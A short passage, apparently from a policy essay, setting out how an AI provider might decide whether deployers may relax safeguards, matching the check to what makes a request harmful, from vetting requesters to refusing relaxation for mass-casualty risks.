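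The best policy depends on which fact would make a request harmful. If the harm is visible in the text, as with hateful propaganda, the provider should test the control. If it depends on who is asking or whether they have permission, the provider needs to vet the requester and check the permission. Deployers can reasonably choose for themselves when the likely harm is mild or falls mainly on them, such as swearing in an internal tool. For the few harms where one failure could kill thousands, the provider should refuse to relax the safeguard unless the design makes that misuse impossible.
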